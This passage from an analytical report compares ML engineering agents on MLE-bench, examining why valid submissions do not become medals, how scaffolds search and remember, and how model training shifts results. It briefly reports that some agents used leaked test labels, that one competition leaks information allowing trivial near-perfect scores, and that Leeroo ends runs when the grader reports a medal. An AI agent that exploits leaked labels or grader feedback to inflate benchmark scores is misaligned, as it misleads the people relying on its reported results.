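If some runs were invalid, the gap was smaller and the shares are somewhat higher. With a valid rate of 90%, for example, MLEvolve's share would rise from 27% to 33%. But choosing perfectly requires the test scores, so a real agent could recover only part of each gain.

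No such measurement exists for AIDE with o1-preview, the best agent of 2024. If its final choice of solution lost it 9 to 13 points, that would account for 14% to 20% of the 66-point gap between its valid rate and its medal rate. But the 9-to-13-point range comes from the Low competitions, where AIDE wins medals most often, and the loss may well be smaller elsewhere.

Unreliable scores can also send the search in the wrong direction, so that the agent never builds a medal-winning program. The table leaves out this effect, but AIRA2's comparison includes it along with the effect the table covers. If every run was valid, AIRA2's gain of 11.3 points after 24 hours would be 21% of the gap.

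By these estimates, the final choice explains up to about a quarter of the gap for agents that submit the candidate with the best self-reported score, and much less for agents that compare their candidates carefully. Most runs that missed a medal never produced a submission that would have won one. With GLM 5.2, half of MLEvolve's runs contained no medal-winning submission.

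## When fewer valid submissions go with more medals: R&D-Agent and ML-Master

If most runs miss a medal because the agent never builds a good enough solution, an agent could submit fewer valid files than a rival and still win more medals. Two systems from 2025 appear to do this. ML-Master, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R&D-Agent, from Microsoft, ran with OpenAI's GPT-5. *MARS* gives these figures for them under the heading of official leaderboard results:

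| | ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | 93.3 ± 1.3% | 53.3 ± 0.0% |
| Above median | 44.9 ± 1.2% | 40.4 ± 0.9% |
| Any medal | 29.3 ± 0.8% | 35.1 ± 0.4% |
| Valid to above median | 48% | 76% |
| Above median to medal | 65% | 87% |
| Valid to medal | 31% | 66% |

R&D-Agent's 53.3% valid-submission rate is probably an error caused by missing results. If it is correct, R&D-Agent failed to submit a valid file in almost half of its runs, but two thirds of its valid files won medals. That could be because GPT-5 is the stronger model, or because R&D-Agent tries ambitious solutions that either crash or win medals.

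### Thirty-five missing competitions

The breakdown by complexity gives the first clue:

| Complexity | Competitions | Valid submission | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 77.3% (17) | 74.2% | 68.2% |
| Medium | 38 | 47.4% (18) | 26.3% | 21.1% |
| High | 15 | 33.3% (5) | 26.7% | 22.2% |

R&D-Agent's valid rate has a standard error of zero in every split, so each of its three passes had the same number of valid submissions in each split (17, 18 and 5). That would be odd if its failures were even partly random.

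The developers' own paper, *R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports different numbers: a valid rate of 96.0% (72 competitions) and an above-median rate of 45.3% (34 competitions), again identical in all three passes. Its bronze, silver, gold and overall medal rates match those in *MARS* exactly.

In the paper, Yang and colleagues tested the parts of their agent on a subset of 40 competitions to save computing time. The subset included the competitions where R&D-Agent, AIDE or ML-Master had won medals, and its 17 Low, 18 Medium and 5 High competitions match the numbers of valid submissions in the table. Most likely, the results behind the leaderboard entry cover only these 40, and whoever did the calculation counted the other 35 as invalid.

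Neither the paper nor the leaderboard confirms this, but a match in all three splits is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Chan and colleagues use a footnote on the leaderboard to mark entries where missing runs count as failures, and R&D-Agent's entry with GPT-5 doesn't have it. The entry's public grading reports should settle the question.

Leaving out 35 competitions didn't affect R&D-Agent's medal rate, because it won no medals in them. All 79 of its medals over the three passes came from 32 of the remaining 40 competitions, and in 21 of those it won a medal on every pass. The omission removed only valid submissions without medals, which made the conversion rate look far too high.

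Leeroo, another agent in the same table, has an even stranger result. Its rates for valid submissions, above-median scores and medals are all 50.7%. According to *MARS*, Leeroo ends a run early if the benchmark's grading code reports a medal. Its other runs seem to count as having no valid submission, so its 100% conversion rate reflects how the results were recorded.

The reversal disappears in the figures from Yang and colleagues. R&D-Agent is slightly ahead of ML-Master in valid submissions (96.0% to 93.3%) and clearly ahead in medals, while the two beat the median about equally often (45.3% and 44.9%). About 37% of R&D-Agent's valid submissions win medals, compared with 31% of ML-Master's. Its whole lead in medals comes from the Low competitions, where it won 15 medals per pass and ML-Master won fewer than 11. In the Medium and High competitions together, each won about 11.

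### How ML-Master searches

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, describe an agent that builds a tree of programs, as AIDE does, but uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which one to work on next. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

UCT = Q / N + C × √(ln N_parent / N)

Here Q is the total reward the branch has earned, N and N_parent are the numbers of visits to the branch and its parent, and C sets how much the search favours less-visited branches. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had ten visits. A branch with eight visits and a total reward of 8 has a value of 1.54. A branch with two visits and a total reward of 1 has a value of 1.57, so the search tries it next, even though its average reward is half as high.

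ML-Master gives a program with a fault −1 point. A working program gets one point if it beats the best validation score so far, one if it fixes a fault in its parent, and one if it completes a series of improvements. The size of an improvement doesn't affect the points. A repair that only gets a program to run can earn as much as a new best score, which may help explain why ML-Master produces so many valid submissions.

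The search also stops working on a program after repeated attempts fail to improve it by more than 0.1%, and it ends each series of repairs after three steps. Three searches run in parallel on different branches. Before the model writes a program, the scaffold gives it the main insights and results from the parent program and from parallel attempts at the same depth. It inserts these notes into the model's reasoning instead of its instructions.

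Liu and colleagues gave ML-Master 12 hours per competition and one A100 GPU. They also ran AIDE once with DeepSeek-R1, the same model ML-Master used. AIDE submitted a valid file in 78.6% of competitions and won medals in 14.7%. ML-Master made about a fifth more valid submissions and won twice as many medals.

### How R&D-Agent searches

R&D-Agent divides the work between a research agent, which proposes ideas, and a development agent, which turns them into programs. It works as follows:

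1. The scaffold gives early ideas a small computing budget, which discourages expensive methods such as combining many models. The budget grows over the following hours.
2. The research agent starts several branches with deliberately different ideas. It then builds on the best solution in each branch and combines their strengths near the end.
3. To propose a change, it identifies the main problem with the current solution and forms hypotheses about how to fix it. It can also draw on ideas from other branches. A language model picks the most promising idea before any code runs.
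4. The development agent writes the program and debugs it on a small sample of the training data. Only a program that works on the sample gets a full run.
5. The scaffold uses one fixed split of the data throughout. At the end, it scores the top solutions from different branches on the same validation set and submits the best.

This is close to the opposite of a gamble on ambitious solutions, since the agent starts cheaply and catches errors before they cost much time. Yang and colleagues measured the value of each part by removing it and running the agent once on the 40 competitions:

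| Version of R&D-Agent | Any medal, out of all 75 |
|---|---|
| Complete (average of three passes) | 35.1% |
| Without sharing ideas between branches | 32.0% |
| Without the common final evaluation | 30.7% |
| Without the growing budget | 26.7% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning about ideas | 26.7% |
| With one chain of solutions instead of branches | 25.3% |
| Without debugging on a sample | 24.0% |

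Debugging on a sample of the data mattered most. Without it, the agent won 18 medals instead of about 26, because it spent too much time running faulty programs on full datasets. A technique for getting code to work can therefore raise the medal rate by leaving time to try more ideas, even if the agent would have submitted a valid file anyway.

The smaller differences in the table are less certain because each reduced version had only one run. The calculation also assumes that the reduced versions would have won no medals in the other 35 competitions, which is reasonable because the complete agent never won any there.

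R&D-Agent lost few medals by choosing the wrong solution to submit. In one pass, it won medals in 26 competitions, and it would have won them in 28 if it had always picked its best solution.

### Both systems with the same models

To separate the scaffold from the model, Yang and colleagues ran ML-Master themselves with the models they used for R&D-Agent. One setup used GPT-5 alone. The other used two OpenAI models, with o3 for research and GPT-4.1 for programming. Both systems had 12 hours and a V100, an older and slower GPU than the A100:

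| Agent and model | Valid submission | Above median | Any medal | Valid to above median | Above median to medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 96.0 ± 0.0% | 45.3 ± 0.0% | 35.1 ± 0.4% | 47% | 77% |
| ML-Master, GPT-5 | 85.3 ± 3.5% | 26.2 ± 1.6% | 16.9 ± 1.2% | 31% | 64% |
| R&D-Agent, o3 and GPT-4.1 | 94.2 ± 0.4% | 44.9 ± 0.4% | 29.7 ± 0.4% | 48% | 66% |
| ML-Master, o3 and GPT-4.1 | 98.2 ± 0.9% | 25.8 ± 1.9% | 18.2 ± 1.9% | 26% | 71% |

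GPT-5 alone can't explain R&D-Agent's lead, because ML-Master won only half as many medals when it also used GPT-5. With that model, ML-Master won a medal at least once in 19 competitions, and R&D-Agent won medals in 18 of those.

In the results with o3 and GPT-4.1, ML-Master had about three more valid submissions per pass than R&D-Agent but almost nine fewer medals. The main difference was that fewer of ML-Master's valid submissions beat the median. Those that did were at least as likely to win a medal as R&D-Agent's.

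Changing the model also affected the two systems differently. When R&D-Agent was switched from o3 and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, its valid and above-median rates hardly changed, but it won about four more medals per pass. With the same switch, ML-Master lost almost ten valid submissions per pass but only one medal, which is within the margin of error. Most of the runs that became invalid had probably not been in contention for a medal.

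ML-Master's results here are much worse than the 29.3% that Liu and colleagues reported. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the slower GPU and the change of model. Another possible cause is that ML-Master writes its notes into the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's models don't normally allow. If so, the reruns tested a weakened version of ML-Master. The developers of a rival system carried out the reruns. The leaderboard also lists 24 hours, not 12, for a very similar R&D-Agent result with o3 and GPT-4.1.

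A fault in the benchmark may have helped R&D-Agent slightly. With GPT-5, R&D-Agent won a medal in all three runs of the kidney tissue segmentation competition, while ML-Master won none there in these tests. Chan and colleagues warn that some files in that competition leak enough information to make a near-perfect score trivial. R&D-Agent's three medals there are therefore weaker evidence than its others, although nothing shows that it used the leak.

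### Plain AIDE and the Fusion version

*MLE-World* also makes a controlled comparison of AIDE versions on 17 Low competitions, with three eight-hour runs on each. The "Fusion" version writes four candidate programs at each step. A small model, trained on records of about 500,000 earlier executions, predicts what each would print, including errors and validation scores. The main model then combines the candidates into a new program, and AIDE executes only that one.

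The predictions helped AIDE avoid faulty code. The share of executed programs that finished without an error rose from 13% to 65%. Fusion also submitted more valid files and had a higher mean percentile rank (47.2 to 36.9), but plain AIDE had twice the gold rate, 11.8% to 5.9%. In counts, the difference is small:

| Version | Runs | Valid submissions | Any medal | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AIDE | 51 | 40 (78.4%) | 11 | 6 (11.8%) |
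| Fusion | 51 | 49 (96.1%) | 11 | 3 (5.9%) |

The difference in gold rates comes from three runs. If the two versions were equally likely to win gold, nine golds would split six to three or more unevenly about half the time. One of the three extra golds came from the competition on insulting comments, where plain AIDE won gold in all three runs and Fusion in two. Both versions won the same total number of medals.

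The evidence that Fusion submits more valid files is stronger: it submitted nine more out of 51. Those extra files explain most of its higher percentile rank, because an invalid submission counts as zero. Among valid submissions, the mean ranks were almost equal, at 49.1 for Fusion and 47.0 for plain AIDE. If plain AIDE had submitted as many valid files as Fusion, and their mean rank had stayed at 47.0, its overall mean would have risen from 36.9 to about 45.

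Four other versions of AIDE in the same experiment used the predictions in different ways. They made 45 to 47 valid submissions and won 9 to 14 medals. All five versions that used predictions made more valid submissions than plain AIDE, but only one won more medals.

Later 12-hour runs also showed that more valid submissions need not improve results much. Fusion submitted a valid file every time and plain AIDE did so 84.3% of the time, but Fusion's mean percentile rank was only 2.1 ± 3.1 points higher. The prediction model had been trained on programs for the same 17 competitions, so Fusion might gain less on new competitions.

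### What a valid rate can predict

Only valid submissions can win medals, so an agent's medal rate can't exceed its valid rate. When the valid rate is above 80%, this limit does little to predict how many medals the agent will win.

ML-Master with o3 and GPT-4.1 had a valid rate of 98.2% and won medals in 18.2% of runs. In tests by the developers of MARS, AIRA-dojo with Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same valid rate but won medals in 37.8% of runs. AIRA-dojo had twice as much time and a faster GPU, which may explain part of the difference in medal rates.

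Valid submission and medal rates can move in opposite directions within one scaffold. When the same developers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in AIDE, its valid rate fell from 84.4% to 82.7% while its medal rate rose from 23.1% to 32.4%. In the High competitions, its valid rate fell from 68.9% to 55.6%, but it won slightly more medals.

A valid rate is more useful for estimating how much an agent could gain from fixing its failed submissions. With GPT-5, ML-Master had 11 invalid runs per pass. If those runs had been valid and had won medals as often as its other submissions, ML-Master would have gained about two medals. Even if all 11 had won medals, its medal rate would have been 31.6%, still below R&D-Agent's 35.1%.

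## Systems that always submit a valid file: what still separates them from a medal

Since late 2025, the strongest agents have submitted a valid file in almost every run, so when they miss a medal, it is nearly always because their solution worked but scored too low.

### Six agents level by level

Chen and colleagues list published results for many agents alongside those of their own Pro² Agent. The tables below compare it with five of the others:

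- FM Agent, from Baidu, which MLE-bench's leaderboard calls Famou-Agent. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The FM Agent*, describe how it works.
- ML-Master 2.0, the successor to ML-Master, presented by Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*.
- MARS, from Google, and MARS+, a version that runs two searches at once on a larger machine.
- MLEvolve, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presented by Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*.

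The table gives percentages of runs. It leaves out agents whose developers say they used leaked test labels.

| Agent | Model | GPU and time | Valid | Above median | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A800, 24 h | 96.9 | 51.6 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 43.6 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | two 4090s, 24 h | 95.6 | 63.1 | 11.1 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 56.4 |
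| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | A100, 24 h | 98.7 | 65.8 | 9.3 | 15.6 | 31.1 | 56.0 |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | two H100s, 24 h | 100 | 74.2 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 33.8 | 62.7 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | H200, 12 h | 100 | 76.0 | – | – | 34.7 | 65.3 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | A100, 24 h | 100 | 84.0 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 70.7 |

The agents used different models and hardware, so this is not a controlled comparison. MLEvolve had half as much time as the others but a faster GPU than most of them. ML-Master 2.0 had collected lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions before it started. Pro² Agent's figures come from a single pass through the benchmark, while the others' come from three. AIBuildAI-2 (70.7%), which uses Claude Opus 4.7, and ScienceFlow (70.2%) won medals about as often as Pro² Agent, but the list doesn't include their valid-submission or above-median rates.

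The next table divides every 100 runs by how far they got, with the best agent of 2024 for comparison:

| Agent | No valid file | Valid, not above median | Above median, no medal | Medal | Above median to medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview (2024) | 17.2 | 53.4 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 57% |
| FM Agent | 3.1 | 45.3 | 8.0 | 43.6 | 84% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 4.4 | 32.5 | 6.7 | 56.4 | 89% |
| MARS | 1.3 | 32.9 | 9.8 | 56.0 | 85% |
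| MARS+ | 0 | 25.8 | 11.5 | 62.7 | 84% |
| MLEvolve | 0 | 24.0 | 10.7 | 65.3 | 86% |
| Pro² Agent | 0 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 70.7 | 84% |

For each of the six newer agents, 84% to 89% of above-median runs won a medal. The agents differ mainly in how often they beat the median. If FM Agent had beaten the median as often as Pro² Agent and still won medals in the same share of its above-median runs, it would have won medals in 71% of all runs, almost exactly Pro² Agent's result.

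For most of these agents, then, runs that miss a medal typically score no better than the median human team. Pro² Agent is the exception, with almost as many runs between the median and bronze (10 competitions) as below the median (12).

### Missed medals by complexity

The overall rates hide a large difference between easy and hard competitions. *MARS* gives results for each complexity split, and for MARS+ they correspond to these numbers of runs over three passes:

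| Complexity | Runs | Valid, not above median | Above median, no medal | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 66 | 3 | 11 | 52 |
| Medium | 114 | 36 | 9 | 69 |
| High | 45 | 19 | 6 | 20 |

In the Low competitions, MARS+ almost always beat the median, and when it missed a medal, it usually scored between the median and the bronze threshold. In the Medium and High competitions, its misses usually scored at or below the median. To win more medals, MARS+ would need to refine good solutions on the Low split and find better approaches on the other two.

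In the High competitions, runs that beat the median usually won gold. MARS+ won 20 medals there, 17 of them gold. ML-Master 2.0 beat the median in 20 runs and won medals in 19, including 15 golds. The split is small, so a few competitions could account for this pattern.

### How the agents improve a working program

All of these agents can write a program that runs. Most of their machinery is for deciding what to try next and recording what earlier attempts showed.

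FM Agent starts with several differently configured agents, which write a varied pool of programs. It groups similar programs and divides the groups among "islands". On each island, a language model repeatedly alters or combines programs, and the islands occasionally exchange their results. FM Agent adjusts how strongly it favours high-scoring programs based on how varied the island's programs still are, which makes it less likely that every program ends up as a variation on one early success.

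Gains from later rounds can be small. Li and colleagues tested FM Agent on predicting credit card defaults, keeping the prediction model fixed and letting the agent change only the features, the quantities calculated from each customer's history. The first version had 1,097 features, such as averages and most recent values, and scored 0.7951. After 53 rounds, FM Agent had added long-term trends and averages weighted towards recent months, and the program had 1,734 features and scored 0.7981. An improvement of 0.003 would move a submission from just below bronze to gold in the toxic comments competition, but it would make no difference where the cutoffs are far apart.

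ML-Master 2.0 has three layers of memory: the full record of the experiments in its current plan, short summaries of earlier plans, and general lessons from other competitions. When it finishes a plan, a language model condenses the record into a summary. In one competition, this limited the text the model had to read at once to about 70,000 tokens instead of more than 200,000.

Zhu and colleagues removed these layers in turn and ran each version once on the 22 Low competitions:

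| Version of ML-Master 2.0 | Valid | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 18 | 16 |
| Without summaries of earlier plans | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Without lessons from other competitions | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Without a record of current experiments | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Without the record of current experiments, the agent can't revise its code in response to results, and it often fails to produce a valid file. Removing the other two layers didn't change the number of valid files, but the agent won three or four fewer medals. Each version was run only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they fit the idea that an agent needs feedback to make a program work and a longer memory to make it competitive.

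MARS splits a solution into several files and tests each one separately, which lets it build larger programs. Its best solutions for the Low competitions averaged 1,104 lines, compared with 475 when it was limited to one file. After each experiment, it compares the new solution with the best one so far and records which change probably caused the difference in score. In a competition to detect cancer in tissue images, for example, a combination of two models scored 0.976, while one of them alone scored 0.982. MARS recorded that the other model had not trained enough and that it should avoid averaging models of very unequal quality.

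MARS also rewards fast programs. It chooses which branch of its search to extend with the reward

R = G × (t / L)^(−0.07)

where G is the validation score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, t is the program's running time and L is the time limit. Of two programs with equal scores, one that runs in a quarter of the time gets a reward about 10% higher (4^0.07 = 1.10). This leaves time for more experiments without making the agent prefer a fast program that is clearly worse.

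When a branch of its search stops improving, MLEvolve shows the model the best solutions from other branches, and the model can reuse parts of them. MLEvolve explores widely early in a run. Later, it more often picks one of the best programs from any branch, with probability inversely proportional to the program's rank. If it chose among the top three, the best would get 55% of the picks, the next 27% and the last 18%.

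Du and colleagues also tested reduced versions of MLEvolve on the Low competitions. The complete agent won 18 medals, 12 of them gold. It won 15 medals with 11 golds when they removed its memory of earlier experiments, and 15 with 9 golds when they removed its new search method. So the memory mostly helped it win medals it would otherwise have missed, while the search method also helped it turn lesser medals into gold.

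### AIRA-dojo with two models

*MARS* reports a cleaner comparison of models, in which AIRA-dojo, the framework built by Toledo and colleagues, ran with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with the newer Gemini 3 Pro under the same conditions. Each version had 24 hours, one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, 12 virtual CPUs and 220 GB of main memory, with no parallel search and no outside knowledge base. Both made three passes through all 75 competitions. The MARS developers ran the tests, and they have an interest in how AIRA-dojo compares with their own agent, but less of one in how the two models compare within AIRA-dojo.

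| Complexity | Model | Valid | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4 ± 8.4 | 62.1 ± 4.0 | 40.9 ± 2.6 |
| Low | Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 78.8 ± 4.0 | 56.1 ± 1.5 |
| Medium | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 ± 0.9 | 31.6 ± 3.0 | 16.7 ± 3.5 |
| Medium | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.4 ± 1.5 | 48.2 ± 2.3 | 29.8 ± 3.8 |
| High | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 ± 4.4 | 22.2 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |
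| High | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8 ± 2.2 | 40.0 ± 3.8 | 31.1 ± 4.4 |

The newer model did better at every level in every split. Over all 75 competitions, the valid rate rose from 83.6% to 98.2% and the medal rate from 24.4% to 37.8%. If the additional valid submissions had won medals at the same rate as the older model's valid submissions, the medal rate would have reached 28.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from better submissions.

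The rise in valid submissions on the Low split is less impressive than it looks. A mean of 89.4% with a standard error of 8.4 points fits only one set of results, with 22, 21 and 16 valid files in the three passes, so most of the failures happened in a single pass.

In the High competitions, AIRA-dojo with the newer Gemini 3 Pro submitted a valid file in 44 of 45 runs. Eighteen of these submissions beat the median team's, while the other 26 did not. Fourteen won medals, including 12 golds.

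### The same models in three scaffolds

AIDE and MARS went through the same tests, so the effects of the model and the scaffold can be separated:

| Scaffold | Model | Valid | Any medal | Valid to above median | Above median to medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 23.1% | 47% | 58% |
| AIDE | Gemini 3 Pro | 82.7% | 32.4% | 58% | 68% |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 24.4% | 46% | 63% |
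| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.2% | 37.8% | 57% | 68% |
| MARS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 43.1% | 56% | 82% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7% | 56.0% | 67% | 85% |

With the newer model, the share of valid submissions that beat the median rose by 10 or 11 percentage points in every scaffold. The share of submissions that were valid rose a lot in AIRA-dojo but fell slightly in AIDE.

MARS did better than the other two at both steps. Its largest advantage was in getting from the median to a medal. With Gemini 3 Pro, 85% of its above-median runs won one, compared with 68% for the others. In the 2024 results, by contrast, this share varied little between agents, and the scaffold mattered mostly below the median.

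MARS's advantage doesn't seem to depend on Gemini. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a random sample of ten competitions from each split, MARS won medals in 55.6% of runs, compared with 20.0% for AIRA-dojo. Higher spending doesn't fully explain the advantage either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and four hours per competition, MARS won medals in 28.4% of runs at an average cost of $9.60. AIDE and AIRA-dojo won medals in a smaller share of runs, even with 24 hours per competition and average costs of $10.60 and $39.00 respectively.

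The leaderboard kept by Chan and colleagues has another case where the scaffold changed and the model didn't. Baidu entered its agent in October 2025 and a second version in December, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The medal rate rose from 43.6% to 59.6%, or 12 more medals per pass, eight of them in the Medium competitions.

MLEvolve gained less from a newer model. It won medals in 61.3% of runs with Gemini 3 Pro and 65.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of three medals per pass. The gain was all in the Medium and High competitions, and its medal rate on the Low split was 80.3% with both models. The developers may also have changed the scaffold between the two entries.

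### How good the first working solution is

An agent can write a working program within minutes. Chen and colleagues measured how competitive these early programs are, and whether they improve when the agent studies the problem before writing any code.

Pro² Agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs short diagnostic scripts on the data to measure memory use and processing time, and looks at samples of any images. From these measurements, it estimates what the full dataset will require.
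2. It draws up its list of problems, searches the web and research papers for ways to solve each one, and gives every possible solution a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. It writes a first program based on the best-supported solutions, tries it on a few small batches of data, and then runs it in full. A separate service keeps the validation labels and returns the score.
4. It then tests one change at a time. If a change improves the score by at least the amount the agent predicted, the agent keeps it and raises its confidence in that solution. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and lowers its confidence.

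The agent sets each solution's testing priority by dividing its confidence in the solution by one plus the number of times it has already worked on the same problem. A solution with a confidence of 0.8 gets a priority of 0.2 if the agent has already worked on that problem three times. A solution with a confidence of 0.5 to a problem the agent has not yet worked on gets 0.5, so the agent tests it first. This keeps the agent from spending the whole run on one problem.

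The researchers compared Pro² Agent with two simpler agents that used the same models, tools and time. The direct coding loop immediately writes a program, then uses its record of earlier changes to choose later ones. The search-augmented agent looks up relevant methods first but doesn't organise them around particular problems. Each agent ran three times on the 22 Low competitions. Results for MARS come from its published records, so they reflect a different model and setup.

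| Agent | Above median | Any medal | Gold | Average distance to bronze | Minutes to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct coding loop | 25.8% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 1.56 | 2.1 |
| Search-augmented agent | 39.4% | 28.8% | 12.1% | 1.23 | 8.4 |
| MARS | 50.0% | 28.8% | 12.1% | 0.96 | 14.8 |
| Pro² Agent | 81.8% | 57.6% | 27.3% | −0.57 | 11.2 |

These figures describe only each agent's first complete solutions, before it used any scores to improve them. The direct coding loop won medals with 8 of its 66 first solutions, the search-augmented agent with 19 and Pro² Agent with 38. All the programs worked, but the better ones used data preparation, models and training methods that suited the competition.

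The distance to bronze puts scores from different competitions on a common scale:

G = (b − s) / (|b − m| + ε)

Here s is the solution's score, b is the bronze cutoff and m is the median team's score, arranged so that higher is better. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the median is 0.86, the bronze cutoff is 0.90 and a first solution scores 0.84. The solution is 0.06 short of bronze, and bronze is 0.04 above the median, so G = 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5. G is 1 for a solution at the median, 0 at the bronze cutoff and negative above the cutoff.

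The direct coding loop's average of 1.56 is therefore well below the median, and Pro² Agent's −0.57 is well within the medal range. The averages should be read with some caution, because G can become very large when the median and the bronze cutoff are close together. If they differ by 0.001, a solution 0.005 short of bronze has a G of 5, and a few such competitions can dominate the average, a problem the medal percentages don't have.

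Web access raises a different concern, because the web has write-ups of many winning Kaggle solutions, which agents may not look up. But another experiment suggests that most of Pro² Agent's head start comes from the diagnosis itself:

| Version | Medal with the first solution | Medal with the best solution in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No list of problems | 10.6% | 56.1% |
| List of problems, without supporting evidence | 47.0% | 77.3% |
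| List with evidence, never updated | 56.1% | 83.3% |
| Complete agent | 57.6% | 89.4% |

Listing the likely problems without evidence for them raised the medal rate of first solutions from 10.6% to 47.0%. Adding the evidence raised it by about nine more percentage points.

The version with no list won medals in 56.1% of runs after 24 hours of improvements, slightly less often than the complete agent did with its first solution. Trial and error can make up for a poor start, but here it took most of a day. The last column counts the best solution each version found, which may not be the one it would have submitted, so the 89.4% isn't directly comparable with ordinary medal rates.

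Some individual runs show the same difference. In the competition on detecting cancer in tissue images, Pro² Agent had a validation score above the gold cutoff after 1.7 hours, while MARS spent its first eight hours on weaker solutions. In the competition on grading eye disease, MARS stayed at 0.9194 for several hours, just under the silver cutoff of 0.9196. It passed the cutoff after about 11 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for Pro² Agent.

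On five of the hardest competitions, the researchers also counted how many techniques from winning Kaggle solutions each agent had found. Solutions with more of these techniques tended to score better. Pro² Agent found more of them than a version without the list of problems. It also scored better when the two had found a similar number, perhaps because it chose techniques that addressed the main difficulty.

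### More golds or more medals

Pro² Agent wins more medals than MARS+ but fewer golds. With 24 hours per competition, they won these medals per pass:

| Agent | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS+ | 9.3 | 12.3 | 25.3 | 47 |
| Pro² Agent | 19 | 16 | 18 | 53 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Pro² Agent finds competitive solutions to problems that defeat other agents, but comes first or near first less often. The same contrast appears in their 48-hour run, which earned the agent only one more gold medal.

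Hardware doesn't explain the difference in golds. MARS+ had two faster GPUs, but the standard version of MARS had a single A100, like Pro² Agent, and still won 23.3 golds per pass out of only 42 medals in total.

How the agents divide their time may be part of the explanation. On difficult competitions, Pro² Agent reached a medal within five carefully chosen experiments, whereas MARS typically tried more than 70 versions of its program. Trying many small variations may work well for raising a sound solution from bronze to gold but poorly for discovering that the whole approach is wrong. The agents also used different models, so this remains a guess.

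Among the other agents, gold accounts for just over half of the medals won by FM Agent, MARS, MARS+ and MLEvolve, but about a third of those won by ML-Master 2.0 and Pro² Agent. *ScienceFlow* is in between, with 22 golds, 17 silvers and 15 bronzes from the best of three runs in each competition.

MLE-bench's headline measure counts all medals equally, so it favours winning medals in more competitions over winning better ones. It also doesn't count progress below bronze. In a competition on rewriting English text in a standard form, the AIDE versions tested in *MLE-World* had average percentile ranks from 2.9 to 53.9, but only one of their submissions won a medal.

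### Training the model for machine learning engineering

Developers can train the model itself instead of building a better scaffold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. This is slow for machine learning engineering because the programs the model writes take a long time to run. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shortened the run time by generating 848 artificial competitions with only 50 to 200 data samples each. Programs ran in 14 seconds on average, compared with 196 seconds on the original MLE-bench data.

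Their reward follows the benchmark's levels. The model earns up to 0.1 for laying out its reasoning correctly, 0.3 for a valid file, 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 each for bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. A valid file earns at most 0.4 if it doesn't beat the median, and at most 0.7 if it reaches bronze but not silver.

The researchers trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, using competitions outside the Low split as patterns for the artificial ones. They then tested the models on the 22 Low competitions in a simple scaffold. For some versions, they first trained the model to imitate solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives numbers of competitions:

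| Model | Training | Valid | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20 | 10 | 6 |

With reinforcement learning, the larger model learned to submit a valid file every time, but 14 of its 22 files didn't beat the median. The smaller model won two more medals after reinforcement learning even though it submitted one fewer valid file. When it had also learned by imitation, it submitted six more valid files but won no additional medals. A difference of one or two medals could easily be due to chance, but the gains in valid files are much larger than the gains in medals.

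The benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on the scaffold. Training raised the larger model's total from four medals to six in AIRA-dojo but left it at three in AIDE.

*MLExpert* (2026) reports that three stages of training raised the share of runs in which a model won a medal on the Low split from 37.9 ± 5.5% to 72.7 ± 2.6%. Training on examples of general agent work raised it to 47.0 ± 1.5%, examples of machine learning engineering raised it to 62.1 ± 1.5%, and reinforcement learning added the rest. The gold rate rose from 22.7% to 50.0% over the three stages, so the training also improved the best solutions. A run without a valid file counts as a run without a medal, so we can't tell from the medal rates how much of the gain came from fixing runs that would otherwise have produced no valid file.

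## How far the medal thresholds create the gap

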